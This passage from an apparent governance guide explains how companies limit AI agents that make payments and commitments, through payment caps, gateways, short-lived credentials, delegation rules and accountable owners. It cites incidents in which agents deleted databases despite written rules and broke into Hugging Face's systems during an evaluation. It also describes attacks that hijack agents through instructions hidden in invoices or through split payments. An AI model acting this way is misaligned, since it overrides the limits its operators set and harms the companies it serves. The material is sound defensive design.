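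Expiry keeps a permission from lasting longer than the reason for it, but a permission can also become outdated within a single task. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions that its software stored at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those decisions to reach account functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. The software should therefore recheck the parts agent's authority for every payment.

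Limits on amounts don't work for promises, because a chat message has no amount for software to check. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The second agent can stop the payment, but the first may have already promised it to the customer. The company should confirm that it will pay before the agent offers a refund.

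### How much money is at risk

The main purpose of the limits is to cap what the company can lose before somebody notices a fault. If every payment is wrong, the exposure is

exposure = min(n × a, D) × t

where n is the number of payments a day, a is the amount of each, D is the daily cap and t is the number of days before anyone notices. With 50 payments a day at $2,000 each and no cap, three unnoticed days expose 50 × $2,000 × 3 = $300,000. A $20,000 daily cap cuts this to $60,000.

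| Illustrative case | Paid per day | Days unnoticed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No daily cap | $100,000 | 3 | $300,000 |
| $20,000 daily cap | $20,000 | 3 | $60,000 |
| The same cap, with a daily check | $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 |
| The same cap, with one day's payments still cancellable | $20,000 | 3 | $40,000 |

The $300,000 and $60,000 figures aren't quite comparable. The $300,000 is based on a faulty agent keeping to its normal pace, but a hijacked one might try to make thousands of payments a day. The $60,000 is the maximum at any pace, as long as the agent can't raise the cap or pay by some other route.

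However, the cap also restricts legitimate payments. If the garages need to make 50 payments of $2,000 a day, the agent can make only ten, and a person has to release the other 40. A company that can't spare the staff might set the cap at $110,000, slightly above its normal volume. This would do little about ordinary errors but would still stop a runaway agent from emptying the account. Checking the payments every day is probably more worthwhile, since it cuts the exposure under the $20,000 cap by two-thirds without delaying any payments.

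The formula also leaves out losses that don't pass through the payment system, such as an order for unneeded parts or a discount the agent promised to every customer who asked.

### Splitting payments

A limit on each payment is easy to get around if it is the only limit. Suppose an attacker sends the garages a forged bill for $30,000. The agent can't pay it all at once, but it can make 15 payments of $2,000, each within the limit. IMDA's example of an approval threshold, where a person approves any payment above a set amount, has the same weakness. The ten $50 coupons in Chen's test got through the same way.

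The $20,000 daily cap stops the eleventh payment. But the agent can make the other five the next day, so a patient attacker still gets the full $30,000. To prevent this, the software has to compare the total paid on each bill with that bill's order, and refuse any payment that has no order.

Limits for each supplier help too, but they don't replace the overall cap. An agent that can pay each of 40 suppliers $5,000 a day can spend $200,000 a day without breaking any supplier's limit. Dakota, whose payment software lets companies set such limits for agents, explains in its documentation that each new payee comes with a new budget, so adding payees raises the total an agent can spend without anyone approving a higher amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee. It treats replacing a payee as adding one, because the new payee starts with nothing spent.

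An agent can also get around a cap by scheduling payments if the software counts only money already spent. Dakota deducts each scheduled payment from the budget for the period when it is due. A cap that resets at midnight would let the agent spend $20,000 at 11.59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later, so the specification counts spending over any 24 hours instead of a calendar day.

### Preparing and releasing a payment

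Separation of duties applies to at least three jobs here: maintaining the supplier file, preparing payments and releasing them. Someone who can both edit the file and prepare payments can replace a real supplier's account number with their own and then submit a genuine bill. The person who releases the payment will see a familiar name and a correct amount, and so may not notice the changed account number.

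The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to design their agents with this separation, giving them roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", clear boundaries between those roles, and delegations that expire. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard than approval by several employees. Segregation of duties works among employees largely because a thief needs an accomplice, and most colleagues would refuse or report the request. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake without colluding, and if both read the same invoice, an instruction hidden in it may mislead both. Using different models would help somewhat, but the agents would still be relying on one document that an outsider wrote.

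The release step should rely on evidence that the preparing agent didn't supply. The usual check, which accountants call a three-way match, compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. Suppose the parts agent submits an invoice for 40 brake discs at $50 each. The release software finds an order for 40 at that price, but a mechanic recorded only four arriving, so it holds the payment. It also takes the account number from the supplier file, not the invoice. An ordinary program can do all of this, and instructions hidden in an invoice can't make it skip a step.

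The check is weaker when one agent can create more than one of the records. If the parts agent can also mark deliveries as received, it can supply two of the three documents itself.

### Who is bound when an agent commits

American law has allowed software to form contracts since long before language models. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states to enact, covers automated transactions. Under Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by doing something they know will make the agent complete the deal.

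The garages therefore can't escape an order merely because no employee saw it. But section 14 doesn't make every automated message a contract, and ordinary contract law still determines the terms. Separate sections of the Act cover attribution, changes and errors, so a company whose agent ordered the wrong part or followed a forged instruction could also raise arguments under those sections.

A company can also owe money when its software has made no contract. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for reduced bereavement fares after booking. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this. The chatbot's answer, which the law firm Lerners reproduces, gave passengers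 90 days to apply. It also linked to a page that contradicted the answer, but Moffatt hadn't opened that page.

Air Canada replied that Moffatt hadn't followed the proper procedure. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the British Columbia tribunal said the airline was also suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) explains that the tribunal found the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and was liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had claimed $880 and received $650.88 in damages. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal didn't expect a customer to check one part of a website against another.

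The chatbot cost Air Canada money because a customer relied on its answer, so reliance should be part of the definition of this tier. Classifying the chatbot by access might have made it look harmless, since answering questions requires only reading. The sum was small, but the same wrong answer can go to many people. If 400 passengers had each recovered as much, the airline would have owed about $260,000, and a limit on payments would not have prevented it.

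The *Moffatt* decision shouldn't carry too much weight, since it came from a small-claims tribunal rather than a court. In a mailing-list discussion (Daly, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Steve Hedley of University College Cork called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal also left open whether suitable contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada didn't produce the relevant parts of its contract. It seems safe enough to draw the narrower lesson that a company shouldn't expect to avoid liability by blaming its chatbot.

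Neither the Act nor the Moffatt decision gives a company much reason to rely on its internal limits. The garages may have told their agent never to spend more than $2,000, but a supplier that receives a $9,000 order through the usual channel cannot know this. In many legal systems, the supplier could argue that the agent appeared to have authority. The company would be in a stronger position if the supplier could see the limit before accepting the order.

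### How one protocol records a buyer's authority

Agent-payment protocols try to make those limits visible and checkable. For example, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records the buyer's authority in "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping protocol called UCP, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

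The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, covers purchases with the user present or absent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the steps when the user is absent:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one listing acceptable goods and shops and the other setting the spending limits.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that ordinary software controls and a language model does not, shows both mandates to the user. It confirms the user's identity, perhaps with a face scan, and signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them. The user can now leave.
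3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of the contents and price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for that exact cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed description, so any later change to the cart would show.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the purchase against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
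6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks the cart against the user's conditions and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches this cart. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

In the worked example, the user authorises the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, for up to $200 and within an hour. The agent buys them for $199. If the user is present, they approve the finished cart directly and the open mandates aren't needed. If the user is absent and the shop isn't sure what they wanted, it can require them to return and confirm.

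The design's best feature is that ordinary code does all the checking. A prompt injection may change the agent's request, but it can't make the credential provider's software ignore a limit. The user can restrict payees, amounts, dates and the number of repeat purchases. These limits cover much of the specification for this tier.

Transactional agents could also get around a payment limit by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. AP2's *Payment Mandate* limits the size of each payment and sets a budget for the total across repeated payments. To apply the budget, whoever checks the mandate has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent under it. AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first was rejected, but it addresses this rule to the agent, which it elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. Whoever checks the mandate should therefore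 also count the purchases made under it.

A developer could also set a limit a hundred times too high by confusing dollars with cents. AP2 defines the limit on each payment in whole cents, so 20000 means $200, but one of its examples sets a limit of 100.50. AP2 doesn't specify whether the budget field is in dollars or cents.

A mandate records what the user approved, but an agent can still make a foolish purchase that meets every condition. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign in place of the user, in which case the record depends on trusting the provider. It also lets one company take on all five of the protocol's roles, including shopping agent, shop and payment processor, which would remove the independence that makes the checks useful. The specification leaves dispute resolution to others, so mandates provide evidence about a bad purchase but don't establish who pays for it.

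AP2 isn't yet a settled standard. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for working to replace passwords, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is drafting specifications. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April and reports that Mastercard contributed its own framework, Verifiable Intent. AP2 starts with payments such as credit and debit cards, with support for real-time bank transfers planned for later. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer will have to rely mainly on its own limits and its bank's.

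### Whether to allow this tier at all

The Five Eyes agencies want agents kept to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They argue that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, because agents may behave unexpectedly and methods for testing them are still immature. They also recommend considering other solutions for repetitive work, which is a strong point against many payment agents. If the amount, supplier and date are all fixed in advance, a standing order will make the payment more cheaply and can't be hijacked by instructions hidden in an invoice.

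*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* reports that no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. It also reports that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agentic AI.

The same paper also provides part of the case for allowing bounded transactions. One of its examples is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for a person to review, and acts only within pre-set rules. The paper argues that a well-designed system that works without approval but has a tested way to stop safely may be safer than one that depends on an inattentive supervisor. A bank that bans systems that work without approval could end up relying on inattentive supervisors instead.

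IMDA is more willing to let organisations manage the risk, but it advises against using the open-source assistant OpenClaw, as supplied, in critical systems, including those that handle financial transactions. The Five Eyes guidance contains detailed advice on approving high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations never used agents for them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether limits can make a transaction low-risk. They clearly can for some transactions, such as a $40 refund to the card used for the purchase. The recipient is known, the refund can't exceed the original sale, and a daily cap limits the damage if the agent issues too many. Contracts and regulatory filings are different, because the consequences of a bad clause or a false statement may have no obvious maximum.

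An organisation adopting this tier could start with refunds to the original card, then add payments to existing suppliers with a three-way match and a cancellation window. Orders can follow once it has seen how often the release software holds a payment and why. Until there is much better evidence about how agents behave, people, not agents, should continue to accept contracts, sign regulatory filings and make any promise that goes beyond approved wording, although an agent may draft all of them.

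## Enforcing a tier's limits

A $2,000 limit on payments protects a company only if a payment of $2,001 fails. The limit has to be in software that the model can't alter, and every action the agent takes has to go through that software. A limit written in a policy or register can't block the payment because neither document changes what the agent's login can do, and a limit written in the agent's prompt changes only the text the model reads.

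### Why instructions don't restrain an agent

An instruction in a prompt makes some actions less likely but can't make them impossible, because the model's output also depends on the rest of its input, including any hostile text. The agents that deleted the SaaStr and PocketOS databases both had written rules against doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

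IMDA advises organisations to block a tool, or allow only certain uses of it, instead of telling the agent to avoid it. If an agent must follow a set procedure, IMDA recommends building the order of the steps into the software. It adds that limits written in prompts tend to differ from one user to the next.

Some limits are hard to write as fixed rules. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. IMDA reports that in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated every detail as required. Software can withhold a field from an agent, but it can't easily determine whether a particular detail is relevant. Clearer instructions, or a second model that checks the first, may be the best controls available for limits like this, but they are not enough to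 protect a bank account.

### One payment from request to log

Suppose a clerk asks the payer agent to pay a supplier's invoice for £640. A gateway, which is ordinary software between the agent and its tools, handles the request in six steps.

1. **Identity.** The agent proves which agent it is with a private key that no other agent has. The gateway finds it in the register, listed as transactional.
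2. **The person's authority.** The gateway identifies the clerk and checks that she may order a payment of this size.
3. **Policy check.** The gateway compares the exact payee, amount and invoice with the tier's limits and the total already paid that day.
4. **Credential.** The gateway obtains a credential that permits this one payment and expires after two minutes.
5. **Action.** The payment tool uses the credential to instruct the bank.
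6. **Log.** The gateway records the agent, the clerk, the limits in force, its decision and the bank's reference number, in a log that the agent can't edit. It records refusals too.

Small changes to the request show what each step contributes.

| Change | What stops the payment |
|---|---|
| Another program claims to be the payer | Identity: it doesn't have the key |
| A warehouse worker asks, not the clerk | The person's authority |
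| The amount is £6,400 | Policy check: the limit is £5,000 |
| A thief finds the credential an hour later | Credential: it has expired |
| A forged invoice leads the agent to pay £640 to a genuine supplier that is owed nothing | None of these, unless the policy check also requires a matching order |

The gateway must also be the agent's only route to the bank. IMDA suggests putting controls where agents connect to company systems through MCP, because software there can filter sensitive data, record every interaction and admit only trusted servers. But if the agent can read a bank key in a configuration file and use it directly, it can pay without going through those controls.

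Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells privacy technology, describes a similar sequence for its own payroll agent in one of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed authorisation. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims, and the most the agent may transfer, which is the base salary bill plus a margin. Sealed hardware checks every action against that authorisation, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware, so the agent receives only reference numbers.

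This is a strong defence against leaks from the agent, because the agent never has the data. It is weaker against mistakes that stay within the limits, such as approving a false expense claim for a permitted amount. Terminal 3 gives no figures for blocked actions or wrong payments.

### Singapore's rules on identity and authority

IMDA's framework has six rules that a company can build into the first two steps and the credential.

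| IMDA's rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, which others can verify cryptographically | Several agents sharing an account, so nobody can tell which one acted |
| The identity is tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department | An account that nobody recognises |
| The record shows whether the agent acted independently or for a named person | Confusing a standing job with an employee's request |
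| A central system issues and tracks all identities and their permissions | Forgotten agents that keep their access |
| Authority is narrow, limited to a time or session, and not transferable, with a set way to request more | Access that outlasts the task or spreads to other agents |
| A person can't give an agent more authority than they have | Employees using an agent to reach what they can't reach themselves |

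When an agent acts for a person, the last rule means that

permitted actions = A ∩ H ∩ T

where A is what the agent's tier allows, H is what the person may do, and T is what the task needs. If the clerk may enter invoices but not release payments, the agent can't release one for her, even though it is in the transactional tier.

On its own, this would prevent most automatic payments, since companies deliberately stop clerks from releasing money. IMDA also allows permissions that depend on the agent's role. The head of accounts payable, who may release payments, could authorise the agent to pay small matched invoices independently. The clerk's request would then start the process but couldn't change the payee or the amount. The log has to record which arrangement applied so that an investigator can tell whose authority the payment depended on.

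A company can test whether an agent stays within its users' access limits. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test an internal assistant with seven user accounts across four areas of the business, or 28 combinations. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions, such as a property user asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. They compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Indirect questions matter because an assistant may refuse a direct request for a figure but later reveal it in a summary.

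### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on agent identity but hasn't yet set any rules. In February 2026, it published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents inside organisations, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

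Several existing standards cover parts of the six-step sequence. OAuth lets one system issue another a limited token. SPIFFE gives running software a cryptographic identity. SCIM creates, updates and removes identities across many systems. NGAC expresses detailed access rules as a graph of users, data and policies.

In the draft, Booth and colleagues raise questions that these standards don't yet resolve. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Others are how an agent should prove that it acts on someone's behalf, and whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data may also see what the agent produces by combining them.

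NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later blog post by two of the same people, is more definite about bad practice. It warns against giving agents an employee's password or a long-lived key. Such a key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it can use it. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that work for only one service. It also describes DPoP, a protocol that makes the caller prove it holds a separate private key, so a thief can't use the token alone. As far as the published accounts show, the token that the PocketOS agent found had none of these protections.

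The project is still at an early stage. The draft has drawn more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for November. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of those responses and still invites comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cyber security centre, and the page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) A company that needs controls this year will have to assemble them from the existing standards.

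### Fixed permissions and permissions issued per task

An agent with fixed permissions always holds every permission its role might need, while an agent with per-task permissions holds only those the current request seems to need. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which Halil Burak Noyan presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes a design for per-task permissions. Each of the design's 15 permissions corresponds to a credential or a control that software can enforce.

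| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Code | Read repositories, propose changes, run code |
| Knowledge | Read the internal wiki, read tickets, write tickets |
| Communication | Read chat, write chat, read email, send email outside the company |
| Data | Read customer records, read databases, make web requests |
| Session | Read uploaded files, export files |

A classifier predicts which permissions each request needs. It can choose only permissions within the department's ceiling, which is the most that any agent in the department may hold. The agent has no input into the prediction, so it can't argue for more access.

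Noyan built synthetic data to test this design. A language model wrote 600 requests from staff in six departments of an invented company, without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions that would complete it. In the first version, 46 labels included a permission that the department's ceiling excluded. Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the policy and generated the data again, which reduced the conflicts to three.

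That 93% reduction shows that the invented rules came to fit the invented requests, not that the design blocked anything. Some of the conflicts disappeared because departments got more access. The data team, for example, gained permission to make web requests so that analysts could add live outside figures to their reports. But the design forbids combining web requests with database reading, so an analyst whose report also needs the company database would lose the web permission.

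To check the model's labels, one reviewer labelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers, making 688 yes-or-no decisions. He then rechecked the disagreements and attributed ten to his own errors and eight to the model's, leaving two unresolved.

| Measure | Before the second look | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) | 0.917 | 0.967 |
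| Requests with every permission right | 68.3% | 85.0% |
| Rate of granting unneeded permissions | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Rate of withholding needed permissions | 8.1% | 4.4% |

The second row matters most to anyone who would have to use such a system. Even after the corrections, about one request in seven had at least one wrong permission, usually a missing one, which would leave the agent unable to finish. The same person produced the human labels and judged the disagreements, so the later figures may overstate accuracy. These results cover only the labels that will train the classifier. Noyan hasn't yet trained it or tested the complete design against an attack.

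The classifier also receives only the first request. An engineering agent might start by reading a ticket about a fault, then need access to the code repository, and then need to run the code. The software must either stop the agent partway or grant all three permissions at the start.

| | Fixed permissions | Per-task permissions |
|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked agent can use | Everything its role allows | What the software issued for that request, or more if the attacker influenced its wording |
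| If the task grows | The agent carries on | The agent stops until it gets more access |
| What the company must maintain | One list for each agent | A list of ceilings, a classifier and a service that issues credentials |
| Best suited to | One narrow, repetitive job | A general assistant with varied requests |

The payer does the same job every day, so a short fixed list with short-lived credentials is probably enough. An office assistant that summarises a web page in the morning and searches customer records in the afternoon has more to gain from limits that change with the task, because it rarely needs both kinds of access at once. A company can start in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, where the agent keeps its usual permissions while the software records each call it would have refused. After a month, staff can see how much legitimate work the new limits would have interrupted.

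Issuing permissions per task doesn't lower an agent's tier. An assistant that gets a payment credential only when someone asks for a payment can still pay people, so it belongs in the transactional tier.

### The confused deputy

Software that checks an agent but not whoever is directing it can let an attacker misuse the agent's access. In the Five Eyes scenario about a procurement agent, an attacker took over a minor tool and used the agent's access to alter contracts. Checks on the agent's identity and permissions would have passed, because its identity was genuine and it was allowed to alter contracts. Nothing checked whether the tool, or the person controlling it, had any right to do so.

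The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection software may also miss the intruder, because such software usually learns normal behaviour patterns and the intruder acts under a trusted identity.

The remedy is to attach the original requester's identity to the request and apply the rule A ∩ H ∩ T at every step. When the procurement agent acts on a request from a scheduling tool, it should be able to do only what that tool may do. If the tool may only read a calendar, a request to change a contract would fail, however persuasive it is.

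The remedy doesn't work against a hidden instruction in a document. Suppose a manager who may approve and change contracts asks the agent to summarise one, and the document contains an instruction to change the payment terms. The request does come from the manager, and she may make that change, so only T, the needs of the task, would stop it, since summarising a contract doesn't require changing it. Booth and colleagues want to track where prompts and data come from, so that a system can consider the source before allowing an action. Software could then refuse any contract change that it traced to an outside document.

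### Permissions checked only at start-up

Checking an agent's permissions only when it starts is fast, but the result soon goes out of date. If an agent restarts every Monday and its owner withdraws a permission on Tuesday, the agent can keep using it for six days. The customer-support scenario from the Five Eyes guidance has this fault and two others that made the damage worse. The organisation gave an outside scheduling component broad access without a proper review, and it didn't separate the support agent from the agents that handled billing and refunds.

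Checking permissions before every action removes the delay in enforcing a withdrawal but adds work for the gateway. For most agents it's reasonable to check every write and every transaction, and to reuse the result of a check on ordinary reads for a few minutes. The software that withdraws a permission should notify the gateway immediately, so the gateway discards any stored result. If that notice never arrives, a credential that expires after two minutes limits how long the agent can keep using the permission.

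### How delegation can raise a tier

Suppose a company's payment software automatically pays any invoice that matches an order and a delivery record. Three read-write agents create those documents, and a fourth plans the work and delegates it to them.

| Agent | Tier on its own | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read-only | Reads stock levels and sends tasks to the others |
| Ordering agent | Read-write | Enters orders for stock |
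| Warehouse agent | Read-write | Records deliveries |
| Invoice agent | Read-write | Files incoming invoices |

No agent in the group has a payment tool. But if a forged message convinces the planner that some brake discs have arrived, the planner can have the other agents enter the order, the delivery and the invoice. The three documents match, so the payment software sends the money. The three-way match offers no protection here because all three records came from one request. The group is therefore transactional, by the same reasoning as for effective permissions.

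One defence is to apply the World Economic Forum's intersection rule at every step of the chain. If Aₖ is the authority that reaches the kth agent in a chain, and Pₖ is what that agent may do itself, then

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Pₖ

so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. NIST describes a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, that aims to carry the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents for this purpose. IMDA's rule that authority isn't transferable fits with it. An agent that delegates should have the gateway issue a new, narrower credential, not hand over its own.

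If the gateway enforces this rule, a planner that may only read can't cause a delivery record to be created. But the planner would then be useless to the warehouse, and somebody might let it act with an operations manager's authority. If the manager may enter orders, deliveries and invoices, the chain works again, but forgery becomes possible again too. The payment software therefore also needs to refuse a payment when two of the three documents trace back to the same request. It can do this only if every agent passes on the identity of the original request.

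Agents can also mislead each other without passing on any authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that accept another agent's invented output as true. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages with fixed fields instead of free text, and that companies limit the memory agents share. A field that accepts only a number can't contain a hidden instruction, although the number may still be wrong.

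### Ownership and temporary delegation

The person who owns an agent and the person who gives it a task have different roles. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a paper about agents on blockchains, define the two separately. Ownership ties an agent to the human who answers for it. Delegation gives the agent one permission for a set period. An agent may act at time t only if

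owned by u, and delegated by u from t₁ to t₂, and t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂, and not revoked

where u is a person. In the paper's example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. When the 30 days are over, the agent can no longer trade, but Alice still owns it and still answers for the trades it made.

Alice may also need to withdraw permission early, so the agent's trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks of the blockchain, about 13 minutes. A withdrawal takes about 20 blocks to become final, so Alice must act within the first 44 blocks, or about nine minutes, to be sure of stopping a trade. The same arithmetic applies to a company with no blockchain. If the withdrawal of an agent's authority takes an hour to reach every system, a 30-minute cancellation window on its payments may be too short.

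The formula doesn't suit most companies as it stands, because it allows only the owner to delegate. In accounts payable, for example, the department head owns the agent and clerks give it work. A company could let the owner set the agent's upper limit and let named staff delegate tasks within both that limit and their own authority.

Ramil and colleagues prove their results mathematically and work through one example, but report no experiments. They also accept that a signed record of ownership can't force anyone to pay compensation beyond money set aside in advance.

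### Agents outside their boundaries in 2026

Several times in 2026, agents exceeded the boundaries their operators had set, in tests and in ordinary use. In the most prominent case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber security evaluation.

One incident doesn't show how often agents misbehave at work, because the rate depends on the model, the task and the agent's access. But even a low rate would be a problem with a busy agent. If one task in a thousand led to an unsanctioned action, an agent that handled 200 tasks a day would take one about every five days.

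NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authority may look for another way to reach its goal, such as by using credentials that nobody has withdrawn. A refused action is therefore useful evidence that an agent may be trying to exceed its limits. If a read-only agent tries to write to a database, the gateway should block the attempt, suspend the agent's credentials and alert a person, because blocking alone would leave the agent free to try something else.

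## Naming an accountable owner

When a gateway suspends an agent, it alerts the accountable owner, who has to decide whether to repair the agent, restrict it or switch it off for good. An organisation should name this owner before the agent starts work, because after a bad payment everyone involved has a reason to say that someone else is accountable.

### Choosing the owner

Four questions narrow the choice:

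1. Who wants the work done, and would have to get it done some other way if the agent stopped?
2. Who can change the agent's limits, or stop it, without asking permission?
3. Who understands the work well enough to recognise a bad result?
4. Who has time to look?

An agent's owner is accountable in name only unless they need its work, can stop it, understand the work, and have time to check it. An owner who doesn't need the work has little reason to pay for repairs, and one who can't stop the agent can only ask someone else to do it. If the agent handles invoices, an owner who doesn't understand them won't notice that a supplier has billed twice, and one who has no time to check them will hear about problems from the supplier instead of finding them.

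The table applies the questions to the invoice agent, meaning the linked reader and payer from the sample register entry.

| Candidate | Wants the outcome | Can change or stop the agent | Understands the work | Has time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh, head of accounts payable | Yes | Not yet: IT controls the switch | Yes | Some, if her deputy takes over other work |
| Lead engineer | Only that the software runs | Yes | The software, but not the invoices | Yes |
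| Finance director | Yes | Yes, through IT | In outline | No |
| Clerk who approves the larger payments | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Nobody passes all four, but Marsh is the best choice because the company can supply what she lacks: a switch that suspends both agents' credentials, the authority to lower their limits, and some hours set aside each month. Teaching the engineer to spot a doubtful invoice would take much longer. To check that Marsh really can stop the payer, the company can ask her to do it on an ordinary afternoon. She doesn't have that power if she has to make three phone calls and the payer is still running the next morning.

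An owner who benefits from an agent may be slow to stop it when something looks slightly wrong, as Marsh might be if the agent saves her team 30 hours a week. Somebody with no stake in those savings, such as a security analyst, should therefore be able to stop it too. For the same reason, Marsh should be able to lower the payment limit on her own but should need the finance director's agreement to raise it.

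### The New South Wales model

Digital NSW's optional guidance from October 2025, one of the most detailed public models, recommends one accountable owner per agent. A business owner is accountable for an agent that automates a business process or serves customers, and an IT owner for one that automates systems or infrastructure. The choice depends on what the agent does, so the invoice agent gets a business owner even though engineers built it. An agent that restarts failed servers gets an IT owner.

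For agents that cover both kinds of work or belong to a group of agents, Digital NSW suggests a primary accountable owner (usually from the business side), a secondary responsible owner (usually from IT), and a system owner who oversees the multi-agent workflow. For the invoice pair, Marsh would be the primary owner and the engineering lead the secondary owner. Marsh could reasonably be the system owner as well, since there are only two agents and both are in her department.

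The system owner matters more when a workflow crosses departments. Suppose accounts payable owned the reader, the treasury team owned the payer, and a forged invoice was paid. The reader's owner could correctly say that the reader only added an item to a queue, and the payer's owner that the payer only paid what was in it. The system owner is accountable for letting the payer pay queued items without checking them.

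The guidance lists 15 duties for an owner. The table groups them and suggests who would do the work for the invoice agent.

| Kind of duty | What the owner has to see to | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and failures | Fix what the agent may do and stop it changing those limits; assign responsibility for each component and task; keep a plan for isolating the agent, reversing its actions or taking over by hand | Marsh decides; engineers build |
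| Monitoring | Track activity, tools and costs; check for errors, bias and gradual changes in behaviour; watch for updates that could affect it; monitor its communication with other agents | Engineers and Marsh's deputy |
| Data and people | Protect data; tell people when they are dealing with an agent; plan for accessibility and for cultural and language differences | Privacy and security staff |
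| Value | Set service levels; compare people alone, the agent alone and both together; review performance; try new ideas where failure is safe | Marsh |
| Staff | Support continuing training | Marsh and the training department |

No department head could do all this personally alongside another job, and some of it, such as training staff to work with agents, is a job for the whole organisation. Digital NSW reduces the load by scaling the duties to the agent's risk and asking for less during controlled testing. It also advises agencies to train owners and their support staff on risk controls, escalation and troubleshooting before an agent goes live. Even so, most owners will have to delegate the tasks and keep only the decisions and accountability for the result.

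### Three to five agents per owner

Digital NSW also limits each owner to three to five agents, unless the agency approves an exemption. At that rate, an organisation with 200 agents would need between 40 and 67 owners. The limit is a useful check on growth, since an organisation that can find only ten suitable people should probably have about 50 agents at most.

The guidance explains the limit only as a way to support oversight and controlled scaling, and gives no evidence for these particular numbers. The limit also counts all agents equally, although five agents that search manuals need far less attention than five that make payments. It could even discourage sensible safety measures such as the invoice company's split of one agent into a reader and a payer, which would have used a second place in Marsh's quota. Counting agents that share a register entry as one would remove that problem.

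Hours are a better basis for a limit. If agent i needs hᵢ hours of its owner's time each month, and the owner has H hours available, then

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ H

Suppose a transactional agent needs eight hours of its owner's time a month, a read-write agent three and a read-only agent one. An owner with 12 hours a month can take one of each, or 12 read-only agents. Five transactional agents would be within the New South Wales limit but would need 40 hours. These figures are illustrative, and each organisation would have to measure its own. Until then, three to five agents per owner is a reasonable limit for agents that can change data, with a lower limit for those that make payments.

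### Singapore and the PwC case

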